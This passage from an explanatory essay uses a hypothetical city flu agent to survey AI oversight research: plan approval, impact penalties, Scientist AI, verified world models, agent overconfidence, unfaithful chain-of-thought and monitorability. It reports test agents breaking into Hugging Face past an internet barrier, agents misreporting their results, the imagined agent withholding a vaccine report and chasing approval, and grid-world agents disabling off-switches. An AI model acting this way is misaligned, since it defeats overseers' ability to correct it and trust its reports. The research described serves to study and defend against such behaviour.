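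Clubic also describes cases that a spending limit would not catch. An agent may pay a supplier's regular bills under $5,000 without asking, but it must stop if the supplier's bank details change, which is a familiar sign of fraud. Another agent is told to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. It must not invent a death in the family, and must instead admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

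thezvi passes on an assessment by Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that letting users override the control of side effects makes no practical difference, given what they could already do. For the user, that is probably right, since a user could always agree to a plan with larger side effects. The change matters more to people outside the agreement, such as theatregoers, because the old rule also told models to prefer methods that disrupt non-users as little as possible.

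Other parts of the rules became stronger. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports longer guidance on telling people about side effects, and says that minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences. Under a new section, models should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and make their actions *legible*, or easy for people to follow. thezvi adds that they should flag any evidence that something has compromised oversight. In Clubic's example, an agent that discovers unmonitored tests of AI models has to stop working and alert people. These are OpenAI's aims, and the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet them.

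Legibility is also a principle in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, puts human oversight first (Fortune, January 2026), but it relies more on the model's judgment than on an agreed record. Its test for manipulation would suit any disclosure. It is a warning sign if Claude is influencing people in ways it would not be comfortable telling them about, or that would upset them if they found out. Delaying the vaccine report fails both parts of the test.

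Anthropic does not ask Claude to explain everything. Claude may keep its reasons for declining a task to itself, but it has to be open that it is declining, and it may not deliberately do a poor job while implying that this is its best. Anthropic also treats checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault.

### Plan approval in coding agents

Programmers already use a simple form of the procedure. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code have a plan mode, in which the agent can read a project's files but not change them. The agent writes a plan, revises it if the programmer asks for changes, and starts editing only after the programmer approves it.

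This suits programming especially well. The person who approves the plan often understands the code, tests can show within minutes whether the result works, and restoring an earlier version of a file is easy, whereas the council cannot undo what happened in December. A coding plan also mostly describes changes to files, with little about their effects on anyone outside the project. Some programmers skip the plan and let the agent apply its changes automatically. OpenAI also accepts this arrangement as a scope, set by the product's design.

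In an early experiment on stopping an agent based on what it says it is about to do, *Thought Cloning* (2023), Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune trained an agent in a simple grid world to produce a thought before each move, using examples that paired each action with the thought behind it. They could then halt the agent whenever a thought showed that it was about to do something forbidden, such as touching a red object. This prevented almost all of the forbidden behaviour, and they could change what was forbidden without retraining. But the thoughts in the training data came from a program that solved the tasks by known steps, and a grid world gives an agent few opportunities for subtle behaviour.

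### Sub-goals that appear halfway

The flu agent's disclosure on 1 December contains nothing about the bad batch of vaccine, because the clinic doesn't report it until the 9th. Protecting confidence in the vaccine then becomes a sub-goal that the agent did not have when the health officer approved the plan. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also formed sub-goals partway through.

The disclosure covers this surprise, since the agent has to stop if a clinic reports harm. But it does so only because somebody anticipated it, as somebody anticipated the supplier's bank details. For anything nobody foresaw, the agent has to notice that it has formed a new sub-goal and judge it important enough to report. This will come up more often as models use more judgment. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to handle situations their instructions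 do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

Two safeguards work even if the agent doesn't notice that something has changed. A shutdown timer forces a new disclosure on 31 December. Ordinary software can also block any tool the plan did not list, so the agent has to request permission before acting on a new idea that needs one.

Stopping partway through a task can itself cause harm. Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon who has doubts about an operation and should decline it beforehand rather than stop in the middle. If the flu agent stops on 12 December, the clinics may already have lost their nurses while half the care homes are still waiting for vaccine. OpenAI asks models that plan an irreversible step to prepare for a sudden stop, for example by saving a copy of the earlier state, doing a dry run or writing down how to undo the step. The city could ask for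 a line under each sub-goal describing what would happen if the work stopped there.

Pauses also take time. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in December and one in 200 raises something new. If the health officer takes a day to answer each of the ten pauses, the plan stops for about a third of the month. Pausing only the affected branch would cause much less delay, because the care-home visits can continue while she decides about the report. She also has to keep reading what she approves, which gets harder the more often the agent asks.

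### Plans too vague to judge

The agent would not have needed to stop if its plan had included the sub-goal "maintain public confidence in vaccination". Vaguer sub-goals are easier to agree to, so the council would have approved this one without discussion, and delaying the report could then have passed as part of the plan.

The health officer can respond by asking "how?" until the agent names actions. She can also forbid anything not named in the plan, so that a vaguer plan gives the agent fewer permissions. OpenAI similarly advises that a scope should allow only the breadth and access the task needs and should settle the most consequential uncertainties about what the user wants. The flu agent's plan is long enough that some vagueness will remain. On 1 December the agent cannot know which care homes will have an outbreak on the 15th, so a precise plan for the second half of the month would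 be partly invented. It makes more sense to approve the first two weeks in detail and the rest in outline, then review the plan on the 14th.

The delayed report is an omission, so the city needs to list the agent's duties as well as its permissions. If the scope requires the agent to publish every clinic report within 48 hours, a longer delay is a breach, which the city can detect by checking how much time has passed.

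That works for reports the city knows to expect. For the rest, the disclosure could include a line for information the agent intends to withhold, and from whom. In December that line would read "clinic's report on vaccine reactions, withheld from residents until spring". Whether the agent would fill it in depends on how training has shaped its honesty, which no form can guarantee.

### Plans that do not bind

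The health officer's approval does not change the model. The plan becomes part of the text the model reads, and the model still chooses each action when the time comes. Late in a long task, the plan may be missing from that text. OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts part of it and prioritises keeping the newest and most relevant parts. An agent that has worked for three weeks has a very long history, and the plan is at the beginning.

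The agent's software can put the plan back in front of the model before each step, so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Limits have to be enforced outside the model to stop an agent that has the plan but departs from it. OpenAI wants a structured record partly so that the platform can check, enforce and audit the scope. Software can easily refuse a payment that would take spending over £50,000, or an action after the deadline.

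The flu agent's most worrying steps that winter would pass those checks. Withholding a report costs nothing, and an alarming notice costs the same in the week of the council's vote as in any other week. Money moved into contracts that the council cannot cancel is still within the budget. The city could require every contract to allow cancellation at a week's notice, and software could check for that clause. But somebody has to read a notice to tell whether it is alarming. The health officer could approve each notice, or a second AI system could compare each one with the plan and send her the doubtful ones.

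Limits outside the model can fail too. OpenAI had published its ban on unauthorised hacking and resource acquisition more than eight months before its test agents broke into Hugging Face. That evaluation was a harsh test of a written rule, but the agents also got past the barrier meant to keep them off the internet.

### Work passed to other agents

If the flu agent passes the care-home job to a second agent with only a number and a date, the second agent may again vaccinate students instead. The health officer would see nothing wrong until the results came in, because she had read only the first agent's disclosure.

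Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, an agent that delegates must make sure everyone it delegates to, and anyone they delegate to, works under the same scope and respects later changes, including requests to stop. As thezvi notes, the 2026 revision adds that a model should not use delegation or indirect action to get round a restriction. So the second agent should receive the whole record, including the words "in care homes".

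Copying the record causes a problem when it limits something the agents use up, such as money. If the flu agent starts ten others and gives each a scope with a £50,000 limit, together they can spend £500,000 without any of them breaking a rule. The limit has to be a shared budget that goes down whenever one of them spends. The same applies to softer limits. A resident might accept one reminder a week, but if ten agents each sent her one, she would get ten a week.

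Authority can also pass improperly between agents, as it did with the "GO" message during the Hugging Face break-in. In Anthropic's constitution, the rule is that when Claude directs other copies of itself, it acts towards them as a user or business customer would and treats what they send back as information, never as instructions. Under this rule, a worker cannot widen its manager's permissions, but the manager could still give it a bad instruction. The second agent's record should therefore come from the city's software, which the flu agent cannot edit, and the second agent should send any new sub-goals straight to the health officer.

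Agents will delegate some of the work to people. OpenAI's rule covers third parties as well as other agents, but a printing firm has no scope record or timer. The flu agent can write the limits into the firm's contract and ask to see a proof before the notices go out. If the council withdraws its approval that afternoon, someone still has to phone the printer.

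## How a system predicts the consequences of its plan

Much of the flu agent's December form consists of forecasts, and the health officer can judge the plan only if they are roughly right and leave out nothing important. Their accuracy and completeness depend on the agent's *world model*, which is whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions. An epidemic simulator written by scientists is one example. A language model usually has no separate simulator, so its forecasts come from the same trained network that writes the plan.

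### From a plan to a forecast

The agent first works through its plan to predict the effects. If a nurse can give 50 doses a day in care homes, 100 nurse-days produce 5,000 doses, which prevent 10 deaths at a rate of one per 500 doses. If the same nurses would otherwise have done 15 check-ups a day, 1,500 check-ups move to January. An error at any step affects every later step. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in what a system observes or remembers can spread into its decisions. A model that is right on 30 days in December still has high average accuracy if it is wrong on the day the vaccine news breaks.

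The agent then assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. The form gives a range of 75 to 95 deaths and assumes that people are equally likely to respond to the notices or ignore them, so the average is 85. If the true chance of a response is one in five, the average rises to 91, but the range stays the same.

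Some of these forecasts are about the agent's own behaviour. For example, the form includes the assumptions that the agent will publish infection figures every Friday and will stop if a clinic reports harm. Unlike a weather forecaster, a planning agent has to predict its own actions, and it may not know what they will be.

### Choosing which effects to report

Every plan has countless effects, and no form could list them all. Notices asking people with a cough to stay at home use paper, give a printer some work, reduce theatre ushers' shifts and leave empty seats on the buses. Someone who stays at home may miss meeting her future husband. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) relates this to the *frame problem*, an old puzzle in AI about how to describe what an action changes without listing everything. Designers cannot practically write a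 separate penalty for every bad effect.

The obvious ways to limit what the agent reports don't work well. If it reports only effects on its goal, it will leave the check-ups off the form. If it reports only large effects, somebody has to decide whom they must be large for, since 1,500 check-ups may be a small share of the city's total but one of them might have found a tumour. The council could supply a list of effects to report, but it would include only those councillors had thought of.

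### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed *attainable utility preservation*, a method that needs no list of bad effects. An action counts as having a large impact if it greatly changes how well other goals could still be achieved. For example, a factory robot that breaks a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase.

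The designer picks a set of other goals, which the agent does not pursue. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score still attainable on that goal after action a in situation s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The agent maximises R_AUP rather than R, the score for the task itself. Dividing the penalty by the scale expresses it as a fraction of the total attainable utility, and λ sets the weight of that fraction.

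In the original version, Q measures what the agent itself could achieve. That would miss a good deal in a city, because an agent could keep its own options intact while closing everyone else's. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead adjust an agent's reward for its effect on other people's ability to reach their goals. Suppose the city puts residents' goals into Turner's formula, scoring each out of 10:

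| | Do nothing | Notices | Close the theatres | Notices, with money locked into contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents see a play | 8 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| A family holds a funeral | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A trader runs a market stall | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| The council changes the agent's budget | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Penalty | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Deaths prevented, on average | 0 | 20 | 20 | 21 |

The scale is 35, the total of the first column. If λ is also 35, each point of penalty counts as much as one death. The notices then score 18, the closure 12 and the locked contracts 11, so the agent publishes the notices and leaves the money alone. If λ is 3.5, the scores are 19.8, 19.2 and 20, and the agent locks the money into contracts. If λ is above 350, it does nothing. The formula doesn't settle how many cancelled plays a life is worth, but it expresses that trade-off as a number, λ, which a council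 could see and change.

The agent could use the same sums to choose which effects to disclose. It would report every protected goal that its plan affects by at least one point, so it would list the plays and the market stall but not the printer's paper.

Because the formula adds up changes in either direction, an agent cannot make up for a lost funeral with film subscriptions. It also penalises improvements, which discourages the agent from resisting if the council decides to switch it off. If the agent did nothing, it would be switched off and could achieve nothing, so avoiding the switch-off counts as a large increase in what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone would not count this increase. For other people's goals, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer one version that counts only losses and another that considers whoever would be worst off. The city could penalise absolute changes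 in the agent's own powers, but only losses for the residents.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds, where an agent could, for example, push a crate irreversibly into a corner or disable its own off-switch. They generated the other goals at random, and five were enough to make the agent cautious. An agent that simulated several steps ahead avoided the side effect in all five worlds. An agent that looked only one step ahead disabled the off-switch, because it could still have done so after waiting a step, and the two choices therefore looked almost the same. The successful agent had a perfect model of its world, which a system acting in a real city would not have. The following year, Turner and colleagues found that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in more complex environments.

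Random goals work in a small grid because almost everything there gets in the way of everything else. In a city, a random goal is unlikely to involve a particular thing residents care about, such as funerals, so people would have to choose the goals. Still, listing what residents care about is easier than listing every way to damage it.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, name three other limitations: somebody has to compute the Q values, the method gives no way to choose λ, and it guarantees no particular rate of harm. Their version replaces the Q values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models. It raises λ after each violation and lowers it slightly after each clean action. With a target of 5 per cent, one violation raises λ by as much as 19 clean actions lower it. In their tests on coding tasks, weaker overseers constrained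 a stronger agent that deliberately worked against them, and violations stayed close to the target. But the adjustment depends on somebody noticing each violation, so λ would not rise if the family quietly gave up a funeral.

### How well current systems foresee results

All of this assumes that the agent can predict what its actions will do. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, tested this ability on 50 small planning tasks. They described each task in ordinary language, and software checked every action against formal rules hidden from the agent. In the hospital tasks, moving a patient leaves a dirty bed behind, and a plan that ignores this side effect can fail.

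The best combination of model and prompt solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When agents acted step by step, the best combination solved only 16. These agents could have checked the current state at any time, but did so before only 7 per cent of their actions. Depending on the prompting method, between 46 and 64 per cent of the advance plans contained an action that was impossible at that point in the plan. Ten tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts.

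These were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which are old and were not trained to reason at length, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The failure to recognise impossible tasks may persist in newer models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which o1-preview, a reasoning model, recognised only 27 per cent of unsolvable block-stacking puzzles.

#### Predicting success

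Newer agents still overestimate their chances of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks and asked other copies of the same models how likely each attempt was to succeed. After reviewing the finished work, copies of GPT-5.2-Codex put the chance of success at 73 per cent on average, but 35 per cent of attempts succeeded. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77 and 22, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61 and 27. Estimates made before the work began were also too high, with Gemini's averaging 99 per cent.

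If an agent were always overconfident by the same amount, the health officer could use its record to correct for it, and read "73 per cent" as about 35. That would fix the average but not tell her which plans will fail. Kaddour and colleagues also measured how well the estimates separated successes from failures, using the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5. Estimates made in advance scored between 0.53 and 0.64, and estimates made after seeing the finished work scored between 0.51 and 0.58. With 100 tasks, the difference between the two sets of estimates is too small to be sure of, but seeing a plausible solution evidently did not help much.

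Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs cut overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more on failed attempts than on successful ones, as they should. GPT's fell equally on both, so the officer would have learned no more than she could by lowering every estimate by the same amount.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found overconfidence when it asked models for estimates before and during coding tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates two skills that such tests can mix up. In a simulated household, its smaller agent was good at telling hard tasks from easy ones early on, with a score of 0.83, but it scored only 0.61 at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

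#### Predicting its own behaviour

To say whether it will stop when the clinic reports harm, the flu agent has to predict its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well 12 models and model variants, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, could make predictions of this kind. They first ran nine sets of tests to measure how often each model did things such as lie under pressure, break company policy or abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Then they asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations and correlated the predictions with the measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model perfectly predicted where its rates were high and low, and 0 would mean no relation.

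Given only a description of the situation, the models scored 0.04 at predicting their own behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking how "capable AI agents in general" would behave did as well, at 0.28. The models appear to understand AI assistants reasonably well but to know little about themselves in particular. They also judged themselves favourably, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

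The average measured behaviour of the other models was a much better guide, at 0.53, so the city would learn more from test results than from the agent's assurances. But that average was almost useless on one of the two tests of following company policy, where models differ most, so there the city would need records of this particular agent. Blandfort and Pawar also tried training each model on its own records, which improved some predictions but changed the behaviour being predicted.

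By contrast, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found some self-awareness in models that had become generally harmful after narrow training. It tested this partly by giving the models a rule that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, then recording which language they used. The models' self-awareness changed when further training corrected their behaviour. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model can more easily recognise that it is broadly harmful than predict what it will do on a particular date.

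None of these experiments asked a model to foresee effects on people outside its task. The hospital experiment with dirty beds comes closest, but its rules named every possible effect. A city can partly make up for this gap by comparing the agent's forecasts with what happened, but it should not rely on the agent to report the results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which agents systematically misrepresented what their own actions had accomplished.

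### Scientist AI

The flu agent forecasts the results of a plan it wrote, and an optimistic forecast makes approval more likely. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose leaving the forecasting to "Scientist AI", a separate system with no goals. One part of the system generates theories that explain the data, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. The other answers questions by taking the weighted average of the theories' predictions.

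Suppose two theories could explain December's reactions to the vaccine. There is a 90 per cent chance that they were a coincidence, and a 10 per cent chance that the batch is contaminated, in which case it has an even chance of seriously injuring someone if clinics keep using it. A system that considers only the more likely theory would predict no danger, while one that averages over both, weighted by their probabilities, would predict a 5 per cent chance of serious injury. As a *guardrail*, Scientist AI would block any action whose probability of harm exceeded a threshold, so a limit of 1 per cent would block further use of the batch. Another system could do the planning. In the example in *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences.

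Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence, but very little ability to act and no goals. The difficulty is training a capable system without it acquiring goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training it on a fixed set of data and never rewarding it for what happens after people use its answers. The data would also distinguish claims from facts. "The agency wrote that the vaccine is safe" would be recorded as a fact about what the agency wrote, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the vaccine is safe.

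The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is provably at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Those values are invented, and the case for small values rests on an argument rather than measurements: to cause a major disaster, a predictor would have to understate harm consistently across many questions, and training does not push it to do so. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, or the safety of any agent built around the predictor.

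#### Doubts about a harmless predictor

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that a forecast can change what it predicts. If a city announces that its theatres will be half empty, some people will stay away as a result. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, shows why this matters even for a system that only answers questions. Suppose a founder asks such a system how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. If their reaction would make either 10 or 90 per cent correct once announced, accuracy cannot determine which answer the system gives, and whatever does determine it will also affect the company's chances.

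An alternative is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast, but Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, since somebody is reading it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave the choice of forecast to surrounding software that follows explicit rules people can audit. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a range of probabilities set by a fixed mathematical rule. That is safer, but a range such as 10 to 90 per cent may be too wide to help a founder.

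*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises reliance on a guardrail. It proves that a separate filter cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful AI. Bengio and colleagues accept part of this and require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. The critics then ask why anyone would use the untrusted system if a trustworthy one is equally capable. One answer is that the trustworthy system doesn't act, and the city needs a system that can book the clinics. The critics also argue that in some situations nobody can judge how harmful an action is without carrying it out, in which case no forecaster would be good enough.

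It is also not hard to turn a predictor into an agent. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges, a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, and then take that action. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that economic pressure to reduce human oversight will also encourage this.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, bases its programme on an explicit world model that people can inspect. A *safety specification* states what must not happen. A *verifier* proves that the plan meets the specification within the world model, or sets an upper limit on the probability that it fails. For the city, the world model might be an epidemic simulator, and the specification might be "fewer than 100 flu deaths, and no closures without a council vote". Nobody needs to understand the agent, because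 the proof concerns its plan.

World models range from a trained network that nobody can read, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider too weak, to causal models that experts have audited and models derived from the laws of physics. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. Human behaviour is harder to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest checking the plan against a set of possible behaviours instead. Allowing for more kinds of behaviour makes the guarantee more trustworthy but weaker. On the December form's figures, for example, the verifier could guarantee fewer than 100 deaths without knowing whether residents will respond to the notices, but it could not guarantee fewer than 90.

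An imperfect model weakens the guarantee further. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent chance of error per day, this lower bound is 73 per cent for December and 40 per cent for all 90 days of the flu plan.

Critics may say that the world is too complex for any such model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That last argument falls short, because experts cannot audit an accurate model buried in a trained network. Systems may be able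 to learn better models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites recent work in which learned models came with a measurable margin of error, although a city is much harder to model.

Even with a perfect simulator, people would still have to choose which effects to consider. The world model has to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, so a proof that flu deaths will stay below 100 does not guarantee that funerals will be protected unless someone included them in the specification.

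## Whether stated reasons match what drives the system

The health officer can check most of the December form against what happens later. She can see whether the infection figures appear every Friday, count the nurse-days and compare the deaths in February with the forecast. She cannot check the agent's reason for rejecting the theatre closure this way. The agent wrote that it rejected the closure because the notices do as well on average and leave the choice to residents. This is a claim about what caused a decision inside the agent, and she cannot infer the cause from the action, just as the city could not infer the agent's goal from its reminder letters. The agent may have given weight to residents' choices, or it may have inferred from last winter's plans that this officer refuses closures and picked the plan it expected her to approve. Either way, she would receive the same form and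 see the same notices.

If an officer who favours closures took over in January, an agent that gives weight to residents' choices would keep recommending notices, while an agent that seeks approval would start recommending closures. The stated reason therefore matters mainly as a guide to the agent's future decisions.

### Changing the cause

Researchers cannot see what causes a system's behaviour, so they change one factor, keep everything else the same, and check whether the behaviour changes and whether the stated reason reflects that. If the system cites a factor that makes no difference, or leaves out one that does, its stated reason is unfaithful.

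Suppose the city runs copies of the agent on the December case 200 times, and in half of the runs adds a line to the file saying that the health officer dislikes closures. The agent recommends notices in 50 of the 100 runs without the line and in 90 of the 100 runs with it, so the line decided about 40 of those 90. If only 10 of the 90 explanations mention the line, then about 30 or more leave out what decided the recommendation, though the officer wouldn't know which ones. The test measures how often explanations are faithful over many runs, but it can't show whether the explanation on the form on her desk is faithful.

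Researchers usually test language models with hints, because a hint is an easy cause to add and remove. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C. Then they ask the same question with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor says the answer is A". If the model now answers A, the hint probably caused the change, although models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the test needs many questions. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning for the second answer mentions the hint. The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions it.

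The idea goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023), which showed that a biased prompt could steer a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. It used six kinds of hint, some correct and some deliberately wrong. Some were harmless, but others should have worried an overseer, such as a note telling the model that it had unauthorised access to the system and then giving the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder, both did better than their counterparts without this training.

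These scores are low, but a model can easily leave an exam hint out of its explanation, since it can adopt the suggested letter without any reasoning. An omission also doesn't show that the model intended to hide something. Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models know little about themselves in particular suggests that some wrong explanations are just bad guesses, though a bad guess about the agent's reasons is no more useful to the health officer than a lie.

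The test has become harder to run because newer Claude models follow hints less often, especially wrong ones, which leaves fewer switched answers to examine. But the problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, describes a test on health questions in which a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave an "independent-looking rationale". Compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra acknowledged the influence more often in its final answers but was less open about it in its reasoning. That is mildly encouraging for disclosure, since the health officer reads the form. It also means that comparing the form with the chain of thought will not always show which of them is wrong.

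### Reasoning that a model has to write down

The best argument for trusting a chain of thought is that a model may have to write down its reasoning to solve hard tasks. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word or piece of a word it produces. To do more, it has to write intermediate results into its text and read them back, much as most people need paper for long division. On a hard enough task, the text is therefore part of how the model reaches its answer. For this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that chains of thought be monitored for signs of an intent to misbehave. They warned that the method was imperfect and that the opportunity to use it might be fragile.

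Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested the argument on 25 open models with a puzzle in which the letters A to D sit in four boxes and a list of swaps moves them around. The model writes down the whole arrangement after every swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the model did not rely on the written steps, the error would not affect its answer. The smallest model in the Qwen3 family carried the error through to its answer 16 to 18 per cent of the time, and the largest did so 97 to 100 per cent of the time. The small models scored low mostly because they could not track the letters. Without written steps, every capable model did no better than guessing once a puzzle had four or more swaps.

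Some earlier studies found that larger models depend less on their written steps. Xin's result suggests that this holds only for tasks a model can do without writing out steps. But larger models can do more tasks this way. On puzzles with just two swaps, the smallest Qwen3 model solved 9 per cent without writing anything, and the largest solved 58 per cent.

The largest model Xin tested is also tiny by current standards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured what leading models can do without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model reached problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the jump is large. The decisions that would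 worry the council rest on much simpler reasoning, such as that news of bad reactions will put people off vaccination.

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, it need not write everything. In the box puzzle, the written steps contain everything the answer depends on. For the December plan, the agent may need to write out the doses and nurse-days because the arithmetic is long, but it doesn't need to write that it expects the health officer to like the result. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes a related distinction between what steps a model took and why it gave a certain answer. It also describes several levels of necessity for written reasoning, instead of treating it as either necessary or not. Xin's experiment is good evidence about steps on tasks that need them, but it gives the officer very little evidence about motives.

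### Five conditions for useful monitoring

Stated reasoning can be useful to an overseer even when it isn't fully faithful. Suppose the flu agent's chain of thought includes "hold the clinic report until spring" with no reason, or with a false one. Anybody who reads that line knows enough to stop the plan. Researchers call how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the system is doing its *monitorability*. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines the term more precisely as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions. The monitor is usually another AI model because there is too much text for people to read. The paper reports that monitors did better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

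*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, and proposes something for developers to report about each.

| Condition | How it can fail | What developers would report |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning, and has to for complex tasks | It reasons internally, without text | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning, and facts about the model's basic design |
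| People can read the text | It drifts into a private shorthand | A readability score from 0 to 4 |
| The text is faithful | It justifies an answer the model had already reached | Scores on several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or colludes with the model | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past it |
| Reading the text adds something to watching actions | The text contains too little, or the actions are revealing enough | Detection rates with and without the reasoning |

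The faithfulness condition needs several tests because a chain of thought can mislead in different ways. The hint test catches justifications written after the fact. In another failure, writing the text helps the model compute, but the words do not describe the computation. Researchers look for this by altering or removing steps, as Xin did, and checking whether the answer changes as it should. The text might also carry hidden content in its exact wording, so researchers reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning and see whether the model does worse. A developer that publishes only hint-test results has left the other failures unexamined. OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning in its wording.

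Davies and Bearman also audited what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by mid-October 2026. All three fully reported how much reading the chain of thought adds to watching actions alone. They earned partial marks on the other four items, typically because they covered a single area or method, or gave a summary instead of raw data. Nobody can compare the companies' numbers directly, because the companies define readability and faithfulness differently and mostly run their own tests. Davies and Bearman want evaluators with deeper access to repeat the audit.

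They argue that publishing the figures would make it embarrassing for a developer to let monitorability decline. Embarrassment may not be enough, since OpenAI published poor results for its model Astra, drew heavy criticism, and released it anyway.

### Less visible reasoning in 2026

OpenAI's results come from tests in which Astra does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. The score multiplies the share of problem cases the monitor identifies by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that identifies 80 per cent of the problem cases and clears 90 per cent of the harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. With access to the reasoning alone, the monitor scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and it usually scored lower with access to everything too.

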